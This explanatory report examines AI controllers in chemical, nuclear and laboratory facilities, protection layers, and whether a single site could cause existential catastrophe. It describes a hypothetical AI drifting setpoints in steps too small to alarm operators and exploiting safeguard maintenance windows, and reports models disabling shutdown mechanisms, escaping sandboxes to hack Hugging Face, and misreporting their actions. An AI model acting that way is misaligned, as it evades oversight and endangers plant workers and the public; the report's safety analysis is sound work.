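# AI in control of hazardous facilities: existential risk and the safety kernel

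## How hazardous plants are controlled and what AI does in them

A hazardous facility is an industrial site that holds enough toxic, flammable, explosive or radioactive material, or enough stored energy, to kill people on or around it if the staff lose control. Examples include refineries, chemical works, nuclear power stations, large dams and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Engineers at these sites most want to avoid a major accident, which is a release, fire, explosion or flood from one site that causes serious harm on or around it.

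Computers have done much of the minute-to-minute work in these plants for decades, following rules that engineers wrote. In the past few years, a handful of companies and laboratories have given parts of that work to AI systems that learned it from data or in simulation. This report uses "controlling AI" to mean an AI system whose outputs change how a plant runs, which excludes programs that only give the staff something to read. The effects a controlling AI could have on a plant depend heavily on the equipment around it, most of which is older than the AI and works without it.

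### One reactor, from sensor to valve

In one kind of chemical reactor, two liquids react in a steel vessel and give off heat, and cold water running through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. A thermometer in the vessel sends its reading to a controller, a small computer, about once a second. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the temperature the plant's staff have chosen (say 80 °C), and works out how far to open the cooling water valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the loop repeats with the next reading.

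Most loops of this kind use a rule known as PID, for proportional-integral-derivative, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, dates to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. If e is the gap between the reading and the setpoint, the rule adjusts the valve opening by

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

where P, I and D are constants that engineers tune for each loop. The first term responds to the gap as it stands: with P at 4% per degree, a vessel at 83 °C gets 12% more valve opening. The second term grows for as long as a gap persists, and the third responds to how fast the gap is widening. PID copes badly with several disturbances at once and with targets that change often. When that happens an operator, a trained person in the control room, sets the valve by hand. Many plants also have a layer of software above the PID loops, called advanced process control, which predicts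 the plant's behaviour from a mathematical model and sends the loops new setpoints. Software was changing setpoints, in other words, well before anyone proposed that a learning system should do it.

The reaction speeds up as it warms, so its heat output rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while the cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the water. Up to a certain point, the cooling can match the heat output and the vessel settles at a steady temperature. Beyond it, heat builds up faster than the jacket can remove it, even with the valve fully open, and the reaction runs away. Engineers therefore define a safe operating envelope, the range of temperatures, pressures, flows and other conditions in which they know the plant is safe, and they set its edge some distance short of the point where a runaway could no longer be stopped. The vessel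 responds only to its physical state, so a runaway can follow the same course whether it began with an operator's mistake, a software defect or an AI's decision, as Koelemij (2026) observes in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*.

### Why the controller does not guard itself

Control loops fail, so plants add protection layers. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident even if the other safeguards have failed. For the vessel above, the safeguards might be layered as follows (the temperatures are invented for illustration).

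| Condition in the vessel | What responds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Around 80 °C | Control loop | Adjusts the cooling water |
| 90 °C | Alarm and operator | A horn sounds and the operator cuts the feed |
| 100 °C | Safety instrumented system | Closes the feed and opens emergency cooling |
| Pressure near the vessel's limit | Relief valve | Opens against a spring and vents to a catch tank |
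| Vessel leaking | Retaining wall, water sprays, fire crews | Limit the spread and the harm |

The response at 100 °C is a trip, an automatic shutdown or other protective action that begins when the plant crosses a set limit. The safety instrumented system that carries out the trip has its own sensors, logic and valves. Its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. For this vessel, that means no feed, plenty of cold water, and a reaction that dies out.

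Having the controller do both jobs with the same thermometer and valve would be cheaper, but a single fault could then disable both control and protection. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the target temperature. The controller detects no deviation and leaves the cooling unchanged while the vessel heats up, and a trip that relied on the same thermometer would never act. If the trip has its own thermometer and valve, it still works, and the plant loses only a batch of product. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, notes that even a capable control system can receive bad data, respond too slowly or make the wrong move in abnormal conditions. He concludes that the control function should never be its own last protection layer.

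The two systems also have different purposes. A controller is used to run production, which is often most profitable near a limit. Yokogawa says one benefit of advanced process control is that steadier operation lets a plant run closer to its performance limits. The trip has no output target. It is also much simpler, so it is easier to test and engineers have few reasons to alter it. Keeping the two separate requires extra hardware, and production is lost each time a trip fires without cause. Plants accept this because process safety, as Koelemij describes it, starts from the assumption that every actor can eventually be wrong. The same assumption applies to an AI, so Koelemij concludes that an AI may optimise a plant but must never also protect it.

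### From advice to control

Koelemij is more concerned with an AI's authority, meaning what it is permitted to change, than with its capability, meaning what it can work out. In his view, an AI that understands a reactor thoroughly but cannot touch it is less worrying than a mediocre one with access to the valves. One of his headings is "Capability Does Not Create Risk. Authority Does," which overstates his argument that risk arises when the two combine.

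Koelemij describes AI authority as a range. At one end, the AI gives advice. It might suggest running a vessel at 78 °C, and an operator decides whether to enter the number. Further along, the AI coordinates units. If several vessels share one boiler, it might decide which starts first when steam is short, while each vessel keeps its own control loop. At the far end, the AI changes setpoints or operating sequences itself, so the vessel goes to 78 °C without an operator entering the number. The path from a digital decision to a physical consequence gets shorter along this range.

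Yokogawa's product literature describes an AI that moves the valve directly instead of changing a setpoint. Direct control of valves is only one measure of authority, since an AI that can move two valves within fixed limits has less power over a site than one that can rewrite any setpoint on it. The first question on Koelemij's checklist is what the AI can change and under which conditions.

Advice can also cause harm. Koelemij grants that recommendations shape what operators do, how they read alarms and when they schedule maintenance. Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, a magazine article for workplace health specialists, imagines a chemical factory in which software directs workers through messages on their phones. Such a system has no physical part, but a bad instruction from it can still send someone into a toxic room. Unlike direct control, advice causes harm only if a person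 acts on it, and that person may notice that something is wrong.

### Where AI is used now

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI systems used for control in hazardous plants. For Great Britain, the closest available data come from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors. Between August and November 2024 they circulated an anonymous seven-question survey, mostly through LinkedIn, which supplied 150 of the uses. They also asked HSE staff to add examples they knew of. Software then converted each free-text description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and matched it to the nearest of four categories, or to "Other" when none was near enough. It categorised 84% of a test sample of 100 descriptions correctly.

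Control of plant or equipment accounted for 21.0% of the uses, or about 52. Health and safety management was the largest named category at 25.9%, and much of it involved using language models to draft risk assessments and similar documents. Monitoring of workers made up 16.2% and maintenance 3.6%, while the remaining third were classed as "Other".

The number of chemical or similar processes under AI control in the sample is probably well below 52, although a few more may be among the uses that the software could not place. The category of 52 also includes driverless quarry vehicles, farm machines, warehouse robots and drones, and Chambers and colleagues give no separate share for industrial processes. Construction, logistics and manufacturing were heavily over-represented in the category, which suggests that many of the 52 are vehicles and machines. One entry, on AI models that set fill-level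 limits dynamically and monitor for overpressure, comes close to the subject of protection, but its description is too short to tell whether those limits guide production or guard against an accident.

Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected, described their own systems with varying expertise, and do not form a representative sample. The survey is also two years old. The regulator was still gathering evidence in March 2026, when HSE (2026) invited engineers in critical infrastructure and the process industries to take part in a new survey on how they use AI tools in safety-related decisions.

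#### A distillation column in Japan

One distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for rubber. The column needs a steady liquid level, and it saves energy by drawing as much heat as possible from waste heat elsewhere in the plant. These aims conflict, and the weather disrupts both. Neither PID nor advanced process control had managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

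Yokogawa and the plant's owner (then part of the chemical company JSR) replaced those adjustments with a reinforcement learning system, a program that learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It trained in a simulator of the plant, and engineers then compared its choices with past and live operating data. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the program moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms, interlocks (devices that block an action unless set conditions hold) and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the program off at any time and return to normal control.

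The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that operators never had to take over and that all products met specification. Over the following year, the system handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS then formally adopted the system, which by 2026 had run for more than four years.

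The operators now only had to watch, which they found hard at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the 35 days operators phoned a manager several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out to be good, but an operator who cannot predict a controller's normal behaviour will have trouble recognising its abnormal behaviour. That weakens the human layer even where the controller performs well.

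All these accounts come from the companies that built or bought the system, or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. They also disagree slightly on a point that matters for robustness. The 2023 announcement says the same AI model kept working after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, while the later account says a new version of the model started up after a shutdown in April 2022. If the accounts are accurate, four good years show that a learned controller can handle two valves on one column. They offer little evidence about how the plant would fare if the controller went badly wrong, because by these accounts it never did. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, did not rest the safety case on the AI's record, and told the audience that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

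#### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have adopted AI quickly but use almost all of it in advisory roles. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA, an assistant that answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and records of past operating experience. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies that piloted it before its release in August 2026. An *IEEE Spectrum* report, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), found that most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer of AI tools in 2026. According to the report, the language models in NIVA and a rival product report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

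Many in the industry expected that AI would not control reactors directly. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) presents one researcher's views under the heading "AI won't take control". Eighteen months later, a learned controller was adjusting PUR-1, a very small, low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team in Idaho sent commands to an auxiliary control rod in the reactor. The team first used a conventional automatic loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in place throughout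 and could override any command from Idaho.

A research reactor is very different from a power station, and the experiment does not show that any utility plans to do the same, though some officials want them to. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna, covered in 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, a US Department of Energy official and other speakers described a future in which AI designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants. Koelemij expects the hazardous industries in general to move the same way, because companies want to use less energy, raise output and employ fewer staff. He infers this from how automation has spread in the past and gives no data on AI itself, but the column at Yokkaichi fits his prediction, since its operators already want to try the system on the polymerisation plant downstream.

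### Two questions

How bad could the worst outcome be if AI's authority widens in this way, from two valves to whole sites and from one site to many that run the same software? Sadowski notes that algorithms have no physical substance. They can raise or lower the danger from the chemicals and machines they control, but they do not directly create new physical hazards. This suggests that the worst outcome at a single chemical plant is a major accident, perhaps a terrible one. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, is a far greater harm, and a plant accident could lead to one only by some further route.

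The other question is whether a safety kernel could prevent the worst outcome even when the AI behaves in ways that nobody foresaw. A safety kernel is a small component that enforces fixed safety rules on every command to hazardous equipment. At Yokkaichi and Purdue, the AI had very little authority, and older safety equipment served as a backup. A more ambitious proposal would put a safety kernel between the plant and an AI of any ability.

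## What it means for a controlling AI to go rogue

In everyday use, "rogue" describes a controlling AI that surprises its operators for any of several unrelated reasons. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, whatever the reason. A narrower definition is more useful for a single plant, because the reason may affect how the behaviour unfolds. Here, rogue behaviour means sustained action by a controlling AI against its operators' intent, either because of aims it learned in training or because someone has taken it over.

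### Four causes of unexpected behaviour

Ordinary error is the most familiar cause. The AI works from a faulty reading, or its picture of the plant is wrong in conditions its training data did not cover. The mistake serves nobody's purpose, and better data would lead to a better action.

A badly specified objective is different, because the AI does exactly what its designers wrote down and the fault is in what they left out. Bengio compares this to a company that obeys the letter of the law while defeating its spirit. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, an online essay for process safety engineers, describes an "obedient but unsafe" AI that maximises the throughput of a crude oil unit at a refinery. The designers correctly forbid it to exceed the equipment's limits, but it learns that running very close to them yields 1–2% more product. This breaks no rule, but it makes a sticking valve or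 a drifting instrument more likely to push the unit out of control.

A learned aim can also conflict with the operators' intent when the written objective is sound. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. An AI that earns reward for steady production may learn to keep production steady or to keep itself running, and the two look alike until somebody tries to switch it off. Bengio describes a related route, in which a system forms subgoals to reach a goal that people gave it. Control over its surroundings is a likely subgoal because it helps the system achieve many other goals.

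The last cause is a takeover by an outsider, who might change the AI's objective or feed it false readings. The AI itself may still be working perfectly. Koelemij warns that an AI with authority over a plant can become the means of an attack as well as its target.

Only a conflicting learned aim or a takeover counts as rogue behaviour under the definition above, although an error or a bad objective can do just as much damage. Some cases are hard to classify. If an AI suppresses an alarm because alarms lower its score, one engineer might blame the scoring and another might say that the AI has learned to deceive.

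### One log, four explanations

The causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, an AI might be allowed to choose any setpoint up to 88 °C for the reactor described earlier, which runs at 80 °C with an alarm at 90 °C and a trip at 100 °C. Over fourteen weeks, it raises the setpoint by half a degree a week, to 87 °C. Output rises slightly, no alarm sounds, and every change is within the AI's authority.

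The safety margin shrinks faster than you would expect from these temperatures alone. Suppose the cooling water is at 20 °C and the reaction at 80 °C gives off half as much heat as the jacket could remove with its valve fully open. By a common rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10 °C, so at 87 °C the heat output is 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as high. The maximum cooling rises by only 12%, because it is proportional to the temperature difference between vessel and water, which grows from 60 to 67 degrees. The reaction therefore uses about 73% of the available cooling instead of 50%. If the plant lost a third of its cooling, it could still hold its temperature at 80 °C, but at 87 °C the vessel would heat up until the trip acted.

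The plant's log would contain setpoints, temperatures, valve positions and output. It would show the cooling valve opening a little further each week, which a warm spring could also explain. Any of the four causes could have produced this record.

| Cause | Why the setpoint rose | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The AI learned from winter data and overestimates the cooling | With corrected data, it holds 80 °C in a simulator |
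| Badly specified objective | The objective rewards output and gives no value to spare cooling | Read literally, the objective favours 87 °C |
| Conflicting learned aim | The objective values spare cooling, but the AI learned to pursue output anyway, in steps too small to alarm the operators | It holds 80 °C in tests and drifts upwards in the plant |
| Takeover | An intruder altered the objective | The running software differs from the approved copy |

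None of this evidence is conclusive. An AI may behave differently in the plant than in the simulator because the simulator is inaccurate, in which case the drift is an ordinary error. An intruder who falsifies the readings leaves the software unchanged. Koelemij expects a skilled attacker to work this way, making small changes that are each plausible but together bring the plant closer to danger.

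### Whether the cause matters

Process safety engineers have good reason not to wait for a diagnosis. The reactor responds only to its physical state, so a working trip closes the feed at 100 °C in all four cases. Koelemij contrasts this approach with AI safety research, which he describes as largely an effort to make the AI itself trustworthy.

Engineers can instead guard the plant's physical state, which requires them to know which states are dangerous and stop the plant from reaching them. They already know how to work on this problem for well-studied reactions. This approach does not require them to establish what an AI has learned, which nobody can yet do reliably, or to foresee every way in which it might misbehave.

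The argument correctly describes what happens once a plant is in a given state. It is weaker on how likely the plant is to reach that state while its safeguards are down, because random errors can come at any time, whereas a capable agent may choose when to act. Suppose technicians take the trip out of service for testing 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. A random error has a 1 in 100 chance of falling within those hours, but an agent that can read the maintenance schedule, and whose aim the trip obstructs, can wait for them. Reliability figures that assume chance failures then no longer describe the risk, even though the trip is as well built as before.

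Such an agent could also search for damaging combinations of changes that might be harmless alone. Koelemij's examples of such changes include delayed maintenance, altered alarm priorities and gradual shifts in setpoints. The most damaging combination and order would seldom arise by chance, but an agent with a good model of the plant could work them out.

An AI can defeat safeguards without malice, or even without going rogue. If it loses reward every time the plant trips, it loses the least reward by running hot while the trip is out of service, and a good optimiser may discover this without anyone intending it to. A badly specified objective can therefore defeat safeguards in much the same way as a hostile aim. For the safeguards, the important question is whether the AI's behaviour responds to their condition, and an engineer can ask that without first deciding whether the AI is rogue.

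Koelemij accepts part of the objection. He adds a question that was not part of traditional process safety, which is whether someone could induce the AI to make unsafe decisions while it appeared to work normally. He would also bar AI systems from changing shutdown logic or trip settings and from bypassing safeguards. These rules stop an AI from creating a weakness but not from exploiting one that technicians create. A plant could close that gap by reducing the AI's authority whenever a safeguard is out of service.

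### Whether software can create a physical hazard

Sadowski set out the principle that software cannot directly create new physical hazards, only "mediate" them. This seems to limit what even a hostile controller could do. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) puts forward the same principle in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, published by its parent agency, the CDC. Sadowski makes an exception for psychosocial hazards, which he says software can create directly. For example, an algorithm that sets the pace of work can cause stress without moving any equipment.

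The trade magazine Lab Manager reports that NIOSH warns algorithms can change how existing hazards arise and can amplify them, through the behaviour of equipment and the timing of processes. According to Sadowski, if the hazards are familiar, workplace safety specialists can measure people's exposure to them with established methods, even without expertise in AI.

The principle holds less well for a controller that can operate every valve, pump and heater on a chemical site with no independent trips. The site's materials and stored energy still cap the harm, because the controller cannot release more toxic gas than the site holds or can make. But below that cap, "mediating" a hazard includes everything from warming a vessel slightly to emptying a tank into the air.

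The cap may also be higher than a list of stored chemicals suggests. A site that keeps bleach and acid in separate tanks may have no chlorine gas, but a controller that can send both to the same vessel can produce some. The chemicals create the gas and the software only brings them together, but a safety assessment that counted only the stored chemicals would miss it. If the controller could also order materials, it could raise the cap itself. The NIOSH principle is therefore a sensible guide to the worst case, provided that engineers count what the equipment can make as well as what the tanks contain, but it does not show how likely that worst case is.

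### Evidence from current models

Evidence that AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions has grown quickly since 2025. Most of it concerns agents that use large language models to carry out long tasks on computers. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that several models sometimes disabled a mechanism meant to shut them down partway through a simple task. Some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, though the rate depended heavily on how the instruction was worded.

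A more serious case occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026. As Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* recounts, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, and had deliberately loosened their safeguards. An agent running on the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the hidden answers to the test. Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that it had found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident the following month, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

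Experts disagreed about whether to call this agent rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it had not gone rogue but had cheated on a task OpenAI set it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task and was so far from what OpenAI intended. He did not suggest that the model had malicious goals of its own. On either view, the pursuit of a high score is enough to explain the break-in, so it is closer to a case of a badly specified objective than of a hidden aim.

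Other cases came to light that summer. The day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company paused the model. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, attributes the model's internet access to a testing company's misconfiguration. That explains how the model could reach the other system, but not why it attacked it.

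In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Jain also faulted how it told users about the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some cases did not accurately disclose its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond a request without checking back.

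Jain's statement gives no failure rates. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents got into some government websites in the US and Australia without the company meaning them to, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports do not link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

#### What the tests imply for a plant controller

These findings apply only partly to plant control. The system at Yokkaichi is a specialised program that reads sensors and moves two valves. It does not write reports that could mislead anyone, and it cannot hack. The findings are more relevant to a controller built on a general-purpose model, which a company might choose because one system could run many units and explain its decisions in words.

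Even for such a controller, the tests show what a model can do, not how likely it is to do it in a year of routine operation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards and set the models a hacking task, which a plant would have no reason to do. A narrow job might make misbehaviour rarer, but a plant controller would run for far longer than most tests and meet conditions that no tester had thought of.

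The results do count against relying on instructions alone. A model told to stay within its task may not do so, so a limit that matters for safety has to hold even if the model ignores its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra also gave inaccurate accounts of its work. If operators asked the reactor's AI why the setpoint had risen, they therefore could not take its answer as evidence, and would need a log from instruments that the AI cannot alter.

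They would also need to look at the whole log. After the July incident, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's full sequence of actions instead of each step in isolation. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this should be standard practice. In the reactor, a check on individual changes would pass all fourteen half-degree steps. But a rule requiring a new safety review before anyone moves the setpoint more than two degrees from 80 °C would stop the drift in the fifth week.

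## Whether one automated facility could cause an existential catastrophe

A rogue AI controller with enough authority over a hazardous site could cause a major accident there. An existential catastrophe is far larger, and most sites could not cause one even if every safeguard failed and the AI tried to do as much harm as possible. The exceptions are biological facilities, because an organism can keep multiplying after it escapes.

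### Three scales of disaster

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grades disasters by scope and severity. Scope ranges from one person to a region, the whole world, and all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A major accident is crushing for many of the people it reaches, but its scope is local, whereas an existential catastrophe is crushing for all, or almost all, future generations.

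A global catastrophe lies between the two. It does serious harm across much of the world, but humanity may recover from it. The term has no precise minimum death toll. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths would be too few to qualify and 10 million would be enough, and the higher figure is a convenient threshold.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Ord's book *The Precipice* lists three forms such a catastrophe could take: extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia.

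The deadliest dam disaster on record killed 230,000 people, by a high estimate. A global catastrophe with 10 million deaths would be about 40 times as deadly, and the extinction of today's 8.2 billion people would be about 36,000 times as deadly.

Even these ratios leave out permanence, which is what makes a catastrophe existential. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% of humanity (82 million people today) could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

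### The argument for a single-site catastrophe

Anyone who thinks that one site could be enough has to defend five claims:

1. The site holds, or can make, a hazard great enough to threaten humanity.
2. The controlling AI has the authority to release it.
3. The safeguards fail.
4. The harm spreads beyond the region.
5. Humanity cannot recover.

All five must be true for the conclusion to hold. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 3% chance. If any one is plainly false for some type of site, that type can be ruled out.

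The best objection to the claim about the size of the hazard comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how a three-person team looked for ways an AI could kill everyone. They concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too dispersed. No chemical works or power station comes near that destructive power. But a hazard that is tiny when it escapes can grow. The same team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, and a pandemic can begin with one infected person.

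Vermeer argues that an AI would need much more than control of one site to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The list is convincing for a campaign to kill every last person, but less so for a release that spreads unaided, since the AI would then need control of the right equipment only once. Vermeer adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But the team studied nuclear war, disease and climate change, and the scientists concerned about mirror organisms (discussed below) worry about accidents as well as misuse.

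Independent protection layers are the obvious answer to the claim that the safeguards fail, but they help less with biological containment than at a chemical plant. An automatic shutdown at a chemical plant that acts late still keeps whatever is left in the tank from escaping, whereas even a small biological escape may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) notes that human error and equipment failure cause accidents with some regularity even in high-containment laboratories.

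Most of what a plant can release becomes less dangerous with distance, which counts against the claim that harm would spread beyond the region. Gas thins out as it travels. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, but the dose to each person generally fell with distance. Only something that reproduces can be as dangerous in a distant country as it was near the plant.

Many scenarios fall short of existential catastrophe because humanity could recover. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why it would not. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*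 that an AI which had taken control from humanity could take its time killing the survivors. That may be true of an AI that already rules the world, but running one plant would not give an AI that much control. A better reply for the single-site case is that some hazards might persist in the environment and keep harming survivors as they tried to rebuild.

### Bhopal, Chernobyl and Banqiao

The deadliest recorded accidents at a chemical plant, a power reactor and a dam did not involve AI, but they give a rough idea of how much harm such sites can do when their safeguards fail.

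In December 1984, a runaway reaction in a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, sent about 40 tonnes of toxic gas over crowded neighbourhoods at night. The state government attributes 3,787 deaths to the gas. Amnesty International, in *Clouds of Injustice* (2004), counted more than 7,000 deaths within days and a further 15,000 over the next twenty years, for a total of about 22,000.

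The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about 30 people within months. Most later deaths are from cancers that doctors cannot trace individually to the accident, so researchers estimate the number from radiation doses. In 2005, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, predicted that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from radiation exposure. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (2006), counted very small doses worldwide and predicted 30,000 to 60,000 deaths. Their figure depends on the assumption that even a tiny dose adds a proportionate risk of cancer.

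The Banqiao dam in central China collapsed during a typhoon in August 1975. According to an official Chinese figure, about 26,000 people drowned. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that eight members of a Chinese political advisory body had estimated 230,000 deaths, including those from the famine and disease that followed the flood. Dozens of other dams failed in the same storm, so both figures overstate the deaths caused by Banqiao alone.

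| Disaster | Lowest figure | Highest figure | World population as a multiple of the highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | 3,787 | 22,000 | 370,000 |
| Chernobyl | 30 (within months) | 60,000 (predicted) | 140,000 |
| Banqiao and nearby dams | 26,000 | 230,000 | 36,000 |
| Threshold for a global catastrophe | 10 million | – | 820 |

A hostile controller could try to do more harm by choosing when to act. But the Bhopal leak already happened at close to the worst time, when people in the dense housing beside the plant were asleep and several of the plant's safeguards were out of service. Even a hundred times Amnesty's figure would be 2.2 million deaths, well short of 10 million.

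As noted earlier, what a site holds or can make caps the harm. Toxic gas, radioactive material and stored water do not reproduce, so the total harm cannot exceed

Q × h

where Q is the quantity that the site can release and h is the most harm that one unit of it can do. Real accidents fall far below this limit, because most of the material never reaches anyone. The formula also explains why keeping smaller stocks is such a good safety measure at a chemical plant, since halving Q halves the ceiling.

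The limit also applies to a case Vermeer mentions, a factory that makes greenhouse gases, but there it depends on the plant's output over time instead of its stock. Some industrial gases warm the climate far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so a factory could in principle harm the whole planet by making them. Vermeer's team estimated that it would take a few hundred million tonnes to leave no part of the Earth habitable. A very large chemical plant makes one or two million tonnes of product a year, so a single site would have to run for a century or more without anyone stopping it.

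### Hazards that multiply after release

For a contagious disease, the quantity on site matters much less. If each infected person infects R others on average, then N₀ initial infections lead to

N₀ × Rⁿ

new infections after n rounds of transmission. With R at 2, one infection would lead to more new infections than there are people on Earth after 33 rounds, if nothing slowed it down. Starting from a thousand infections would save only ten of those rounds. A laboratory that cut its stock of a pathogen by a factor of a thousand would therefore gain a little time, where a chemical plant that did the same would have removed nearly all of its hazard.

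The value of R matters far more. When R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. In 1978, smallpox infected a woman who worked above a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and the official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory. She died, and her mother caught the disease and recovered. Smallpox is a self-multiplying hazard that had killed hundreds of millions of people earlier in the century, but quarantine and vaccination pushed R below 1 in time to stop this outbreak at two cases.

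A laboratory accident with a new and highly contagious disease might go much worse, and could easily kill 10 million people. Killing everyone is harder, because an epidemic runs short of people to infect. In the simplest mathematical model, a disease with an R of 2 infects about 80% of the population before it fades, even if nobody takes precautions, which leaves more than 1.6 billion people uninfected. A more contagious disease would infect more people, but in a real epidemic people also take precautions. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design pathogens with close to 100% lethality, and that the main obstacle to killing everyone is that some communities are isolated. To reach those communities, an AI would have to act far outside the laboratory, with powers that control of one building would not give it.

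This reasoning supports a low probability, but it is less secure than the limit on how much harm a chemical plant could do. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a very small probability, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose experts put the yearly risk of extinction from a laboratory at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Engineers can check for a comparable mistake about a chemical plant by checking how much material is in the tanks and what the equipment can make, but nobody can check in the same way how a pathogen that does not yet exist would spread.

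### How far automated laboratories have come

An AI could release a pathogen only from a laboratory that held or could make one, and only if it could work the equipment. Laboratory automation has made quick progress toward the second condition. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes how the company connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company. The two companies wanted a cheaper way to make proteins in a liquid that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The trade magazine R&D World reports that the system tested 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and produced nearly 150,000 data points. OpenAI reports that production costs fell by 40%.

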